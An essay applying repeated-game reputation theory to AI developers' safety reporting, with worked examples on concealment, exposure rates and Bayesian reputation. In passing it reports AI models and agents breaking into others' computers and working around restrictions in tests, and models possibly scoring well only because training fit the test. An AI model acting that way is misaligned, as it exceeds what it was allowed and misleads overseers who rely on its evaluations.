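# Can an AI developer keep a reputation for honest safety reporting when outsiders cannot check its data?

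## Safety reporting as a repeated game

Developers of advanced AI systems regularly publish statements about how safe those systems are, but outsiders (customers, investors, regulators and the public) can confirm only some of these statements. A developer may report that a model broke into a stranger's computer during a test, that a model did badly on an evaluation of its ability to help someone make a weapon, or that the training data came from licensed sources. Outsiders decide how far to rely on these statements. A few months later, the developer has a new model and publishes new statements, and outsiders have to decide again.

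Safety reporting is a repeated game when a developer regularly issues reports and outsiders decide each time whether to believe them. Game theorists call a single round the stage game. Repetition matters because if a developer misleads outsiders now, they may not believe its later reports. Whether that prospect is enough to keep the developer honest depends heavily on what outsiders eventually find out.

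### What developers report, and why they might not

Some of this reporting is now compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The definition is narrow, and three of its four parts apply only once harm has happened. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so the public cannot read them, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary.

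Evaluation results are easier to find. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. But published results are often hard to confirm. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, and the average was about 40 out of 100. The companies reported extensive evaluations, but often without the detail an outsider would need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, and a model that has already seen the questions can score well by recalling the answers.

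Wan and colleagues found that training data is among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. European Union law now requires a public summary of it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must list the top 10% of the domains the provider scraped (smaller firms may list fewer), and a provider that publishes no summary risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The required detail varies by data source, to protect trade secrets. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider, though fines were not possible until August 2026. Even a full summary is the provider's own description of a dataset that few others will ever see.

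People act on what developers disclose. A hospital may choose a supplier partly on its published evaluations, and a novelist may read a training-data summary to decide whether to sue. Legislators also rely on these disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to verify it.

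Honest reporting carries risks for the developer. A good incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that such a report is useful to anyone trying to prevent the next incident and about as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to establish what the company knew. Concealment avoids that legal risk, at least for a while, and avoids alarming customers.

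How often companies give in to this temptation is hard to measure. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported 33 of them (1.7%) in those filings. Leaving an incident out is not necessarily dishonest, because securities law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would care about, and one bad chatbot answer is a small matter to a company of Alphabet's size. On the other hand, the incidents came from databases that depend on press coverage, so the 1,901 do not include anything a company hid successfully.

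### Three cases of checking

Here, a check is any later event from which outsiders learn whether a statement was true, such as an audit, a leak, a lawsuit or a complaint from a victim. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, lists four routes by which the public had learned of that year's break-ins by AI agents. Only one was disclosure by the developers. The others were independent research, disclosures by the companies whose systems the agents had entered, and disclosures by government evaluators.

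Statements differ in how likely they are to meet a check, and the theory gives different answers for three cases.

Outsiders can check some claims later. For example, a developer may state that none of its models entered anyone else's systems last quarter. If one did, the system's owner may have logs that prove it. In the idealized version of this case, the truth always comes out before the next report.

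Outsiders may be able to check a developer's data only sometimes, or only with error. An employee, for example, may leak an incident or keep quiet. The exposure rate, *q*, is the probability that a concealed incident comes to light before the next report, and in this case it lies between 0 and 1. An outside laboratory that repeats an evaluation may also get a different score for innocent reasons, which makes an honest developer look dishonest.

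When outsiders never check a report, *q* is 0. Much of what happens inside a company comes close to this. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that models which developers use internally to automate their own research face limited outside oversight. Some claims would be hard to check even with full access. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. If a company reports a good score on a test of whether a model behaves well, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the model to do well on that test.

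The same kind of statement can move between cases. Training data may go unexamined for years until a copyright suit forces the records open.

### One round of reporting

A small numerical example makes the incentives easier to follow. Take a developer that issues one report each quarter. Every quarter there is something awkward to report, say a test in which a model worked around a restriction. The developer can report it honestly, or conceal it behind a report that looks just as complete. Outsiders cannot tell which kind of report they are reading, and they must either rely on the developer or ignore it. The payoffs are these:

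| | Developer reports honestly | Developer conceals |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders rely** | developer 1, outsiders 1 | developer 2, outsiders −1 |
| **Outsiders ignore** | both 0 | both 0 |

If outsiders ignore the developer, they also learn nothing about whether it was honest. A real developer has some quarters in which nothing awkward happens and an empty report is true. Supposing that something awkward happens every quarter avoids this complication.

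Let *p* be the probability outsiders assign to this quarter's report being honest. Relying on the report gives them 1 if it is honest and −1 if it is not, for an expected value of 2*p* − 1. Ignoring it gives them 0, so they rely on it only if *p* is at least one half.

Now suppose there is a single round, and outsiders know that the developer is opportunistic, meaning that it tells the truth only when doing so benefits it. If outsiders rely on its reports, the developer gets 2 from concealment and 1 from honesty, so it conceals. Outsiders expect this and ignore the reports, so both sides get 0. Each would get 1 if the reports were honest and outsiders relied on them, so the developer would commit to honesty if it could.

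A developer could promise to be honest, but economists would call that promise cheap talk, a message that can be sent freely whether or not it is true. Honest and opportunistic developers would make the same promise, so outsiders learn nothing from it. Legal penalties can make false statements riskier. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. But a fine deters false statements only if someone can discover that they are false.

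### Why repetition is not enough

A developer that expects to publish safety reports for years has a reason not to sacrifice its credibility for one quarter's gain.

Honest reporting breaks down if everyone knows which report is the last. Suppose there will be exactly twelve reports, and outsiders always learn the truth about each report they relied on before the next one appears. In the twelfth round the developer has no future trust to protect, so it would conceal problems, and outsiders ignore its report. Both sides know this in the eleventh round, so honesty then cannot earn the developer any later trust. It would conceal problems in that round too, and outsiders ignore that report as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Twelve rounds of honest reporting would have been worth 12 to each side, but each gets 0.

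This way of solving a game from its end is called backward induction. The conclusion would be the same with a thousand rounds instead of twelve. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, gives the equivalent result for a seller whose customers cannot judge quality before they pay. Over any fixed number of sales, the seller makes no effort in the only equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of plans from which no player gains by departing alone. Many people doubt that anyone behaves this way, and their doubt has some merit, because the argument requires every player to be certain of the others' motives and to reason through every round.

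Backward induction starts from a known last round, so it doesn't work if the game goes on forever or, more realistically, if there is always some chance of another report. The discount factor, δ, matters instead. It is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's, so a patient player has a δ near 1. It can also account for the chance that there is no next report. A developer that weights next quarter at 0.98 and sees a 90% chance of another report has a δ of about 0.88 (0.98 × 0.9).

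Suppose outsiders rely on the developer until they discover a concealment and ignore it for ever afterwards. Honesty in every round is then worth

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A developer that conceals now gets 2 this period and nothing afterwards. Honest reporting brings 1 every period, worth 1/(1 − δ) in total, so honesty is at least as good if δ is at least one half. Cabral derives the same kind of condition for the seller, who must care enough about future sales to forgo the saving from shoddy work.

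Repeating the game indefinitely makes trust between an AI developer and outsiders possible but does not guarantee it. Permanent distrust is also an equilibrium. If outsiders expect the developer to conceal problems in every round, they will ignore every report, and the developer then has no reason to report honestly.

The temptation also varies. Cabral shows, for borrowers whose investments do better in some periods than in others, that trust has to survive the period in which cheating is most attractive, and a good average is no help. Suppose concealment usually pays the developer 2 but pays 5 in the quarter before it sells shares to the public. To stay honest in that quarter it needs a δ of at least 0.8. Outsiders who know this might sensibly trust it less just then. (A chief executive who plans to leave next year is also in a game with a known end, whatever the horizon of the company.)

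The threat to stop listening works only if outsiders learn of a concealment. The calculation assumed that they always find out before the next report. If they never do, the developer can collect 2 in every round, and honesty is not the better choice however patient the developer is.

### Beliefs about what kind of developer it is

The discussion so far has assumed that outsiders know the developer is opportunistic and only need to predict what it will do next. In practice, they are unsure what kind of company it is. Cabral uses "trust" to mean expecting someone to *do* something and "reputation" to mean believing someone to *be* something.

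Game theorists represent outsiders' uncertainty about a developer with types. The honest type always reports truthfully, even against its own interest, while the opportunistic type does so only when it benefits. The developer knows its own type, but outsiders do not. They start with a prior, the probability they assign to the honest type before seeing any report, and revise it as evidence comes in. The revised probability is the developer's reputation.

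The rule for revising it is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to see with a crowd. Imagine 100 developers, of which 20 are honest types, so the prior is 20%. Suppose that the opportunistic ones report truthfully half the time in the first round. Then 60 of the 100 reports are truthful, 20 from honest types and 40 from opportunists. If a check later confirms that a particular developer told the truth, it is one of those 60, and the chance that it is an honest type is 20 in 60, or one third. In symbols, with prior μ and a probability *h* that an opportunist reports truthfully,

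new reputation = μ / (μ + (1 − μ)*h*).

Under the same assumption about opportunists, a second confirmed report would raise the figure to one half. If a check instead reveals concealment, the reputation drops to 0, because honest types never conceal. If there is no check, all 100 reports look alike to outsiders, so the figure stays at 20%.

Reputation therefore differs from *p*, the chance that this particular report is honest. In the first round, outsiders thought the developer was probably an opportunist, but *p* was 60%, which was high enough for them to rely on it.

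The example assumed that an opportunist would sometimes tell the truth. In 1982 the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson explained why it would, even when the last round is known. Their explanation requires a notion of equilibrium that covers beliefs as well as actions, because outsiders act on their beliefs about the developer, and the developer anticipates those beliefs when it chooses its own actions. In a sequential equilibrium, every player acts optimally at every point in the game, given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the players' strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

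The phrase "at every point" excludes empty threats, since a player must be willing to carry out its plan even in situations the plan was supposed to prevent. The qualifier "wherever the rule applies" is needed because Bayes' rule gives no answer after an event that had probability zero. For example, suppose the strategies have both types reporting truthfully in round three, but a check then finds a concealment. Kreps and Wilson handle such cases by imagining that players make very rare mistakes and asking what outsiders would conclude as the mistakes become rarer still. An honest type by definition never conceals, so the mistake must have come from an opportunist, and the developer enters round four with a reputation of 0.

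## Reputation in a game with a known end

If outsiders know that a developer is opportunistic, and everyone knows how many reports are still to come, the developer cannot earn their trust even once. In 1982, three papers in one issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*, by different combinations of Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, showed that this conclusion fails if the other side has even a small doubt about what kind of player it faces. An opportunist then gains by maintaining that doubt, which requires behaving well for most of the game.

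### A small chance of tit-for-tat

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, study two players, Row and Column, who choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. They play a fixed number of rounds, and each sees everything the other has done. One round pays as follows:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
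| **Row cooperates** | both 1 | Row *b*, Column *a* |
| **Row defects** | Row *a*, Column *b* | both 0 |

Here *a* is greater than 1 and *b* is negative, so defecting scores higher in any single round, whatever the other player does. Also, *a* + *b* is less than 2, so taking turns exploiting each other scores lower than steady cooperation. A player's final score is the sum over all rounds. If both players are certain to be rational, backward induction implies that they defect in every round. Kreps and colleagues call this result disturbing because people in experiments commonly cooperate for a while.

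They then add a doubt. Column thinks there is a small probability *q* that Row can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and afterwards copying whatever Column did in the round before. Otherwise Row is rational and can do as she likes. (In this model *q* is the probability of tit-for-tat. Everywhere else the letter stands for the exposure rate.)

The last rounds of this game are very complicated. Kreps and colleagues do not try to solve them, but they prove that the number of these rounds stays below a fixed limit, however long the game is.

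The proof begins with what Row loses by revealing that she is rational. If she does something a tit-for-tat player never would, such as defecting just after Column cooperated, her rationality becomes common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Backward induction applies again from that point, so both defect until the end for a total of 0.

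A rational Row therefore answers a defection with a defection. Cooperating would show that she isn't playing tit-for-tat, which would have defected, and she would then earn nothing in later rounds. Defecting also earns her more immediately.

Now consider what Column can count on when *n* rounds remain and he has just cooperated. He could go on cooperating until Row defects, and defect ever after. Against tit-for-tat this earns him *n*. Against a rational Row, the worst outcome is that she exploits him once, which costs him *b*. So he expects at least

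*qn* + *b*.

If he has just defected, Row will defect next whichever type she is. If he cooperates anyway, he gets *b* this round and returns to the better position with one fewer round left, so he can guarantee himself *q*(*n* − 1) + 2*b*.

Row's guarantee follows from Column's, because she could choose to play tit-for-tat herself. (Column's guarantees still hold if she does.) Tit-for-tat repays every defection one round later, so the two players' totals can differ by at most *a* − *b*, the gap that one unanswered defection opens. Row therefore expects at least

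*q*(*n* − 1) + 3*b* − *a*.

Suppose Column has just cooperated and Row is deciding what to do with *n* rounds left. If she defects, she gets at most *a* now and nothing afterwards. If she cooperates, she gets *b* at worst in this round, and then at least *q*(*n* − 2) + 3*b* − *a* from the *n* − 1 rounds that follow. Cooperating is better when

*b* + *q*(*n* − 2) + 3*b* − *a* > *a*, or *n* > (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*q*)/*q*.

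As long as more rounds than this remain, a rational Row plays exactly as tit-for-tat would. Column learns nothing by watching her, so *q* stays at its starting value.

With *a* = 1.5, *b* = −1 and *q* = 0.1, the bound is (3 + 4 + 0.2)/0.1 = 72 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, Row therefore plays tit-for-tat for at least the first 928. A game of 50 rounds is shorter than the bound, so the formula does not guarantee any tit-for-tat play.

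Column might still defect during this long stretch, but Row retaliates each time. A defection followed by a return to cooperation brings Column *a* + *b* over two rounds, when cooperating would have brought him 2. If he takes this loss more than a certain number of times, he would have done better to cooperate throughout, and that number does not depend on the length of the game. Kreps and colleagues also consider equilibria where no other equilibrium would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In these, neither player defects while more than 1 + (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*q*)/*q* rounds remain. This threshold is 73 rounds in the example.

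These bounds are loose, as Kreps and colleagues point out. If *q* is 1, Column is certain that he faces tit-for-tat. With the same *a* and *b*, the formula still allows defection in the last 10 rounds, although one would expect it only in the last round. The 72 rounds are therefore a limit on how early cooperation can break down, and cooperation may well last much longer.

Cooperation can survive even weaker doubt. Suppose Column knows that Row is rational, but Row is not sure that Column knows. Kreps and colleagues show that Row will keep playing tit-for-tat until near the end, hoping to deceive Column, and that Column will act as if deceived because he profits too. Cooperation also survives when they add further layers of doubt, such as when Row knows that Column knows, but Column is unsure whether Row knows this. Backward induction rules out cooperation only if Row's rationality is common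 knowledge, and it is hard to think of a company whose motives are common knowledge in that sense.

### When the doubt is about payoffs

A player who can only play tit-for-tat is odd, because no single-round payoffs, added up over the game, would make anyone behave that way. Kreps and colleagues therefore try a second model, in which each player thinks the other may enjoy mutual cooperation. In the table's notation, such a player has an *a* below 1 and would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

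Cooperation until the last few rounds is again an equilibrium, but only if each player is uncertain about the other's tastes. Suppose everyone knows that Row is an ordinary player with *a* above 1, and only Column's tastes are uncertain. Row will defect in the last round, so Column will defect too, even if he enjoys mutual cooperation. Nothing that happens earlier can change this, so both players defect in every round, as before.

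Even when each player is unsure about the other, cooperation is only one of several equilibria. Two players who each know that the other enjoys cooperating will still defect if each expects the other to defect. A player using tit-for-tat avoids this problem by cooperating first and rewarding cooperation, whatever anyone expects.

### From chain stores to safety reports

The other two papers of 1982 concern a puzzle posed by the economist Reinhard Selten. A chain store has branches in many towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open. The chain can fight with ruinously low prices or share the market. Fighting costs more than sharing in any one town, but it might deter rivals in later towns. Backward induction rules out this deterrence, because the chain has no reason to fight in the last town.

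Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, let the rivals suspect that the chain enjoys fighting. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, let them suspect that it follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. In both papers, an ordinary chain is then willing to fight early rivals to look tough, even when the suspicion is slight. In one of Kreps and Wilson's cases, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain enjoys fighting keeps every rival out until ten towns remain.

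Their method also solves the reporting game. Suppose again that there are twelve quarterly reports, and that when outsiders rely on a report, they learn whether it was honest before the next one appears. When they rely on a report, the developer gains 1 if it is honest and 2 if it conceals something. Outsiders gain 1 if the report is honest and lose 1 if it is not, so they rely on it if they think it is at least 50% likely to be honest. There is no discounting for now. The only change is that outsiders start with a 1% prior that the developer is the honest type.

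Let *n* be the number of reports left, counting the current one. In the last report (*n* = 1), an opportunist conceals, so outsiders rely on it only if the developer's reputation is at least 1/2.

With two reports left, an opportunist with a reputation of at least 1/2 should be honest. It earns 1 now, keeps its reputation, and earns 2 by concealing in the last round, for a total of 3. Concealing now would earn it 2 and then nothing in the last round.

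An opportunist with a lower reputation randomises between honesty and concealment. If it were certain to be honest, outsiders would learn nothing from an honest report, its reputation would stay below 1/2, and they would ignore the last report, so it would do better to conceal straight away. If it were certain to conceal, an honest report would prove that a developer was the honest type, and the opportunist would want to send one. It is therefore honest just often enough that a confirmed honest report raises its reputation to exactly 1/2. Outsiders are then indifferent between relying on the last report and ignoring it, and they rely on it half the time. This makes the opportunist indifferent too, since honesty brings an expected 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, the same as concealing now.

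By Bayes' rule, a reputation of μ rises to 1/2 after an honest report only if honest reports had a probability of 2μ. Outsiders need that probability to be at least 1/2, so with two reports left they rely if μ is at least 1/4. The same reasoning one round earlier gives 1/8. In general, outsiders rely with *n* reports left if the developer's reputation is at least

(1/2)ⁿ,

and an opportunist is honest for certain if its reputation is at least (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹.

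A reputation of 1% lies between (1/2)⁷, about 0.8%, and (1/2)⁶, about 1.6%. The opportunist is therefore honest for certain until seven reports remain, and then it begins to randomise. If outsiders keep relying on it and checks keep confirming its reports, the game goes like this:

| Reports left | Reputation | Outsiders rely | An opportunist is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 8 | 1% | always | always |
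| 7 | 1% | always | 64% of the time |
| 6 | 1.6% | half the time | 49% |
| 5 | 3.1% | half the time | 48% |
| 4 | 6.3% | half the time | 47% |
| 3 | 12.5% | half the time | 43% |
| 2 | 25% | half the time | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | half the time | never |

The pattern is easier to see with 100 developers, of which one is the honest type and 99 are opportunists. All 100 report honestly for five quarters. In the sixth quarter, with seven reports left, 36 opportunists conceal something and checks expose them. If outsiders keep relying on the remaining 64, half of the remaining developers conceal something and are exposed each quarter, which leaves 32, then 16, 8, 4 and finally 2. One of the last two is the honest type, and the other conceals something in the final quarter.

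The opportunist's expected total over twelve quarters is 7. It would earn 12 if it could commit to honesty, and 0 if outsiders were certain it was an opportunist. A longer game lengthens only the honest stretch at the beginning, so with 100 reports the expected total is 95.

The size of the prior matters little. Halving it lengthens the uncertain stretch at the end by only one report. Even with a prior of one in a million, outsiders would rely on every report until twenty remained, which is the last five years if the developer reports quarterly.

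The end of the game also hurts honest developers. If outsiders don't rely on a report during the last six quarters, they learn nothing from it, so the developer's reputation stays the same while the reputation it needs doubles, and outsiders never rely on its reports again. Even an honest developer has only a 1 in 64 chance that outsiders will rely on all of its last six reports.

Discounting has little effect unless it is heavy. Kreps and Wilson find that a moderately patient chain behaves as before, with only the rivals' odds of entering adjusted, while a very impatient one gives in to the first rival. In the reporting game, the opportunist conceals in the first quarter if the discount factor is below one half, the same cutoff as in the game without an end. Above that cutoff, every threshold stays the same, and the only change is that outsiders need to rely on the reports somewhat more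 often in the last rounds.

The chain store in Kreps and Wilson's model responds to a rival that has already entered, whereas a developer may have to write its report before it knows whether anyone will rely on it. This order of moves allows a second equilibrium, in which outsiders ignore every report and the opportunist conceals everything because nobody is reading. The equilibrium disappears if there is always a small chance that someone relies on the report anyway and finds out whether it was true, because a single confirmed report would convince outsiders that the developer was the honest type. A developer therefore cannot build a reputation unless it has some readers from the start.

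### Why doubt about one side is enough

The reporting game needs only a 1% chance of a developer that always tells the truth, whereas the prisoners' dilemma needed either the special tit-for-tat type or doubt about both players. The requirements differ because the other side's incentives differ once it is convinced of a player's type.

In the prisoners' dilemma, if Column believes that Row will cooperate no matter what, his best response is to exploit her, so a reputation for unconditional cooperation is no use to Row. Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, note that adding a type that always cooperates has no effect on that game, while the equally simple type that always fights is enough to create a reputation effect in the chain-store game. If outsiders believe that a developer always reports honestly, their best response is to rely on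 its reports rather than exploit it. This is what the developer wants, and it holds in the last round as well as the first.

Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, give a commercial example with the same structure. A firm chooses between high and low effort, and its customers choose between a customised product and a standard one. Customers want the customised product only if the firm chooses high effort. If the number of rounds is fixed and customers have no doubt about the firm's motives, it never does. But if customers think there is a small chance that the firm always chooses high effort, an ordinary firm can build a reputation for doing so, even though everyone knows what the customers want.

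Outsiders may also have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson analyse a chain that faces the same rival repeatedly, when each side may secretly be the kind that never gives in. Both take losses while waiting for the other to yield. A regulator that wants to be known for never accepting a company's word might end up in a similar standoff with a developer.

### What the result takes for granted

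In all three papers, players see what others did in the past. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, rivals do not observe the chain's profits, but they know every move it has made. The reporting game similarly needs checks that show, before each new report, whether the last one was honest. If checks never reveal anything, outsiders begin the twelfth quarter with the same 1% probability they started with.

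The checks were also error-free, and a single concealment permanently reduced the developer's reputation to 0. Kreps and Wilson admit that they made reputation easy to destroy in their own model. They suspect that this fragility is part of what makes reputation powerful, since a chain store takes more care of a reputation it could lose in one move.

Outsiders must also believe that the developer might be committed to honest reporting. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, stresses that customers must assign some positive probability to a firm that always makes an effort. If the only alternative they consider is a firm that never does, the set of equilibria hardly changes. A good record of safety reporting can therefore influence an outsider who has any doubt that every company hides what it can, but not one who is certain of it.

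Finally, everyone knows how many reports are left. The timetable above depends on that, and so does the fact that trust starts to fail with exactly seven reports to go.

### Choosing the type to get the answer

The honest type was a convenient choice. Kreps and Wilson suspected that an analyst could get any result from this kind of model by cleverly picking the improbable type. If so, the result depends on how the analyst picks the players' initial doubts, and, they wrote, "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this".

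Four years later Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that the suspicion was largely right. Their simpler construction uses any pattern of play that gives everyone a better average payoff than some equilibrium of the single round. Each player has a small probability of being a special type, who follows the pattern until someone departs from it and then plays the single-round equilibrium for good. Ordinary players then also follow the pattern until near the end. In a long enough game, even a small chance that the others are all special types, and so of many good rounds, is worth more than the one good round a player would get by departing, with many poor ones after it. For two players, a harder theorem covers any average payoffs that exceed what each can secure against a hostile opponent.

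The construction supports partly dishonest safety reporting just as well as it supports honest reporting. Suppose a developer reports two incidents honestly, hides the third, and repeats this for as long as outsiders rely on every report. Over three quarters, outsiders gain 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is better than the 0 they get from ignoring every report, and the developer gains 4. If there is a small probability that the developer is committed to this pattern, and a small probability that outsiders are committed to tolerating it, then a long enough game has an equilibrium in which an ordinary developer hides every third incident and ordinary outsiders knowingly tolerate it.

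Kreps objected that the harder construction depended on odd conclusions about players who departed from the expected path, and that the equilibrium might not be stable. Fudenberg and Maskin replied that the result still holds if the special types occasionally act at random, which makes every departure possible, so that Bayes' rule always applies.

They did not think this made the approach useless. An analyst can still argue that some types are more believable than others, and can judge an equilibrium by how believable its required type is. The honest developer does fairly well on that test, because outsiders have surely considered that a company might be telling the truth. Few of them have considered that it might be committed to lying every third quarter.

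Weinstein and Yildiz show that any committed type, however peculiar its plan, can be replaced by a rational player with unusual beliefs about the payoffs in each round. Their construction relies on players not knowing their own payoffs, and on payoffs that may differ a good deal from the ordinary ones. If all the possible payoffs are very close to the original ones, and a single round has an obvious solution, as in the prisoners' dilemma, reputation has no effect however long the game is. The honest developer could be modelled more simply, as a company whose engineers would resign over a cover-up, so that it always does worse by concealing than by being honest. For reputation to matter, outsiders must find such a company conceivable. A company that gains only slightly less than usual from concealment would not be enough.

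A stronger reply is to find a minimum payoff without working out the equilibrium. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) considers a player whose opponents think it might always play the strategy it would most like to commit to. If the player is patient enough, it earns at least nearly as much in every equilibrium as it would from that commitment. This holds even if the opponents think other types are possible, including types chosen to undermine the result.

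The argument in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) limits how often an honest report can surprise outsiders. They ignore a report only if they think it less than 50% likely to be honest. If they then learn that it was honest, Bayes' rule more than doubles the probability they give to the developer being the type that always reports honestly. Starting from 1%, that probability can double only six times before it would pass 100%. Outsiders therefore ignore an always-honest developer for at most six quarters, which matters little to a patient developer with no last report in sight. An opportunist can copy the honest developer's behaviour, so in equilibrium it cannot do much worse than that developer.

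This reply has two weak points when the player is an AI developer. First, it requires outsiders to learn the truth even about reports they ignored. In the running example they do not, so they could ignore an honest developer forever without ever seeing anything they did not expect. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying when opponents cannot tell some strategies apart. Second, the reply assumes that opponents care only about the current round, which fits a customer choosing a chatbot for the month better than it fits a regulator. Wolitzky explains that a far-sighted opponent can be harder to convince because it may suspect that the player will stop behaving well as soon as the opponent responds with trust.

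Aumann and Sorin (1989) reach a similar conclusion by restricting the types to players with limited memories. Under this restriction, if a game has one outcome that everybody likes best, every equilibrium in which players don't randomise comes close to that outcome. The reporting game has no such outcome, because the developer likes successful concealment best.

### Not knowing which report is the last

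Rational players can also sustain cooperation without any unusual types. In *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known*, Neyman (1999) keeps both players in the prisoners' dilemma rational but gives them slightly imperfect knowledge of how many rounds there will be. The players always know the number to within a fixed margin, and they almost always know it exactly. Usually, each also knows that the other knows it, and that the other knows that they know, and so on for many steps. In an earlier discussion paper, the margin was one round either way.

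Backward induction rules out cooperation only if both players know which round is last and each knows that the other knows. Without that shared knowledge, cooperation is still possible. In *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, Salmi (2024) similarly finds that partners can keep cooperating when each privately knows a date by which their joint work must end, even if the two dates are so closely linked that the partners come arbitrarily close to sharing one known deadline.

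AI developers seldom know which safety report will be their last, and their readers know even less. This uncertainty removes the strongest reason to expect trust to unravel backward from the last report, but outsiders still cannot infer from it which equilibrium they are in. Under Neyman's result, players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, but mutual defection in every round also remains an equilibrium.

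## Honest reporting when the truth comes out later, always or sometimes

The classic models assume that everyone sees what a player has done, as a chain store's rivals can see whether it cut its prices. Readers of a safety report see only what the developer wrote, and they find out only later, if ever, whether it was true. Economists who study advisers, market tipsters and company managers have worked out what happens when people learn the truth late, rarely or imperfectly.

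### The adviser who might be an enemy

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers someone who must repeatedly decide whether to trust an adviser with unknown motives. The adviser may be a friend, who wants the decisions to go well, or an enemy, who wants them to go badly. The person learns the truth after each decision. Because an enemy can also claim to be a friend, the adviser can become credible only by supplying accurate and valuable information over time.

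An enemy also gives good advice for a while, then lies when enough depends on the decision. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that in such models the enemy typically builds trust and then exploits it, which destroys trust from then on.

A record of accurate reports can be weak evidence that a developer is honest. Suppose outsiders start with a 20% prior that a developer is the honest type, and it then reports a series of minor incidents that later checks confirm. If an opportunist would have reported those incidents too, because hiding them would have gained it little, Bayes' rule leaves the probability at 20% however many the developer reports. One accurate report of an embarrassing failure, which an opportunist might have hidden, can therefore improve the developer's reputation more than fifty accurate reports of trivial ones.

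The stakes can also grow too large for any reputation to withstand. Take the reporting game with no last round, a discount factor of 0.9, and checks that always reveal the truth before the next report. Honesty brings the developer 1 every quarter, so the later quarters together are worth

0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9.

In an ordinary quarter, concealment brings the developer 2 and honest reporting brings 1. By concealing, the developer would gain 1 and lose 9, so it stays honest. But if concealment in some quarter brings an extra gain above 9, an opportunist conceals, even though it knows that it will be exposed and that nobody will believe its reports again.

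If outsiders know in which quarter the developer will be tempted to conceal, they can ignore that report and rely on the developer again afterwards. They can also trust the earlier reports, which they could not do before a known last report, because the developer still has later trust to protect. A hidden temptation does more damage. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance each quarter that the developer would gain 12 by concealing, and only the developer knows when. Outsiders still do well to rely on the reports, since nine in ten are honest, but on average the first report to deceive them is the tenth.

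Steadily rising stakes are less of a problem. If every payoff grows by 5% a quarter, the value of future trust grows as well, to about 17 times the current quarter's honest payoff. The danger is a quarter in which concealment brings a far larger payoff than honesty will bring afterwards, perhaps because a rival is about to release a stronger model.

The reporting game also favors honesty somewhat, because an honest developer earns 1 even when its news is bad. *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) gives an example in which honesty earns less. A construction firm proposes one project per term to a succession of mayors, and only a third of the projects are good for the city. The firm gains 1 whenever a mayor approves a project, whether or not the project is good. If the firm is honest, it wins approval a third of the time, so its future credibility is worth δ/(3(1 − δ)). That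 outweighs a lie worth 1 only if δ is above 3/4, whereas a δ of 1/2 was enough in the reporting game. At a δ of 0.9, the firm's future credibility is worth 3, compared with 9 in the reporting game. A developer that loses customers every time it reports an incident is in a similar position, and the higher the base rate of incidents, the less its honesty earns.

### When the truth comes out only sometimes

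Now suppose that the exposure rate, *q*, is less than 1, so some concealed incidents stay hidden. Suppose also that checks never accuse an honest developer. A low exposure rate has different effects on how much outsiders can learn from a clean record and on whether concealment is worth the risk to the developer.

Start with the record. Compare the honest type with a developer that conceals something every quarter. After *n* quarters, the honest type certainly has a clean record, while the concealer has one with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With a prior of μ, the reputation that goes with a clean record is

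μ / (μ + (1 − μ)(1 − *q*)ⁿ).

With a prior of 1%, the reputation reaches 50% once (1 − *q*)ⁿ falls to 1/99. If *q* is 0.1, this takes 44 quarters, or 11 years. If *q* is 0.01, it takes 458 quarters, or more than a century. If *q* is 0, (1 − *q*)ⁿ is always 1, so the reputation stays at 1%.

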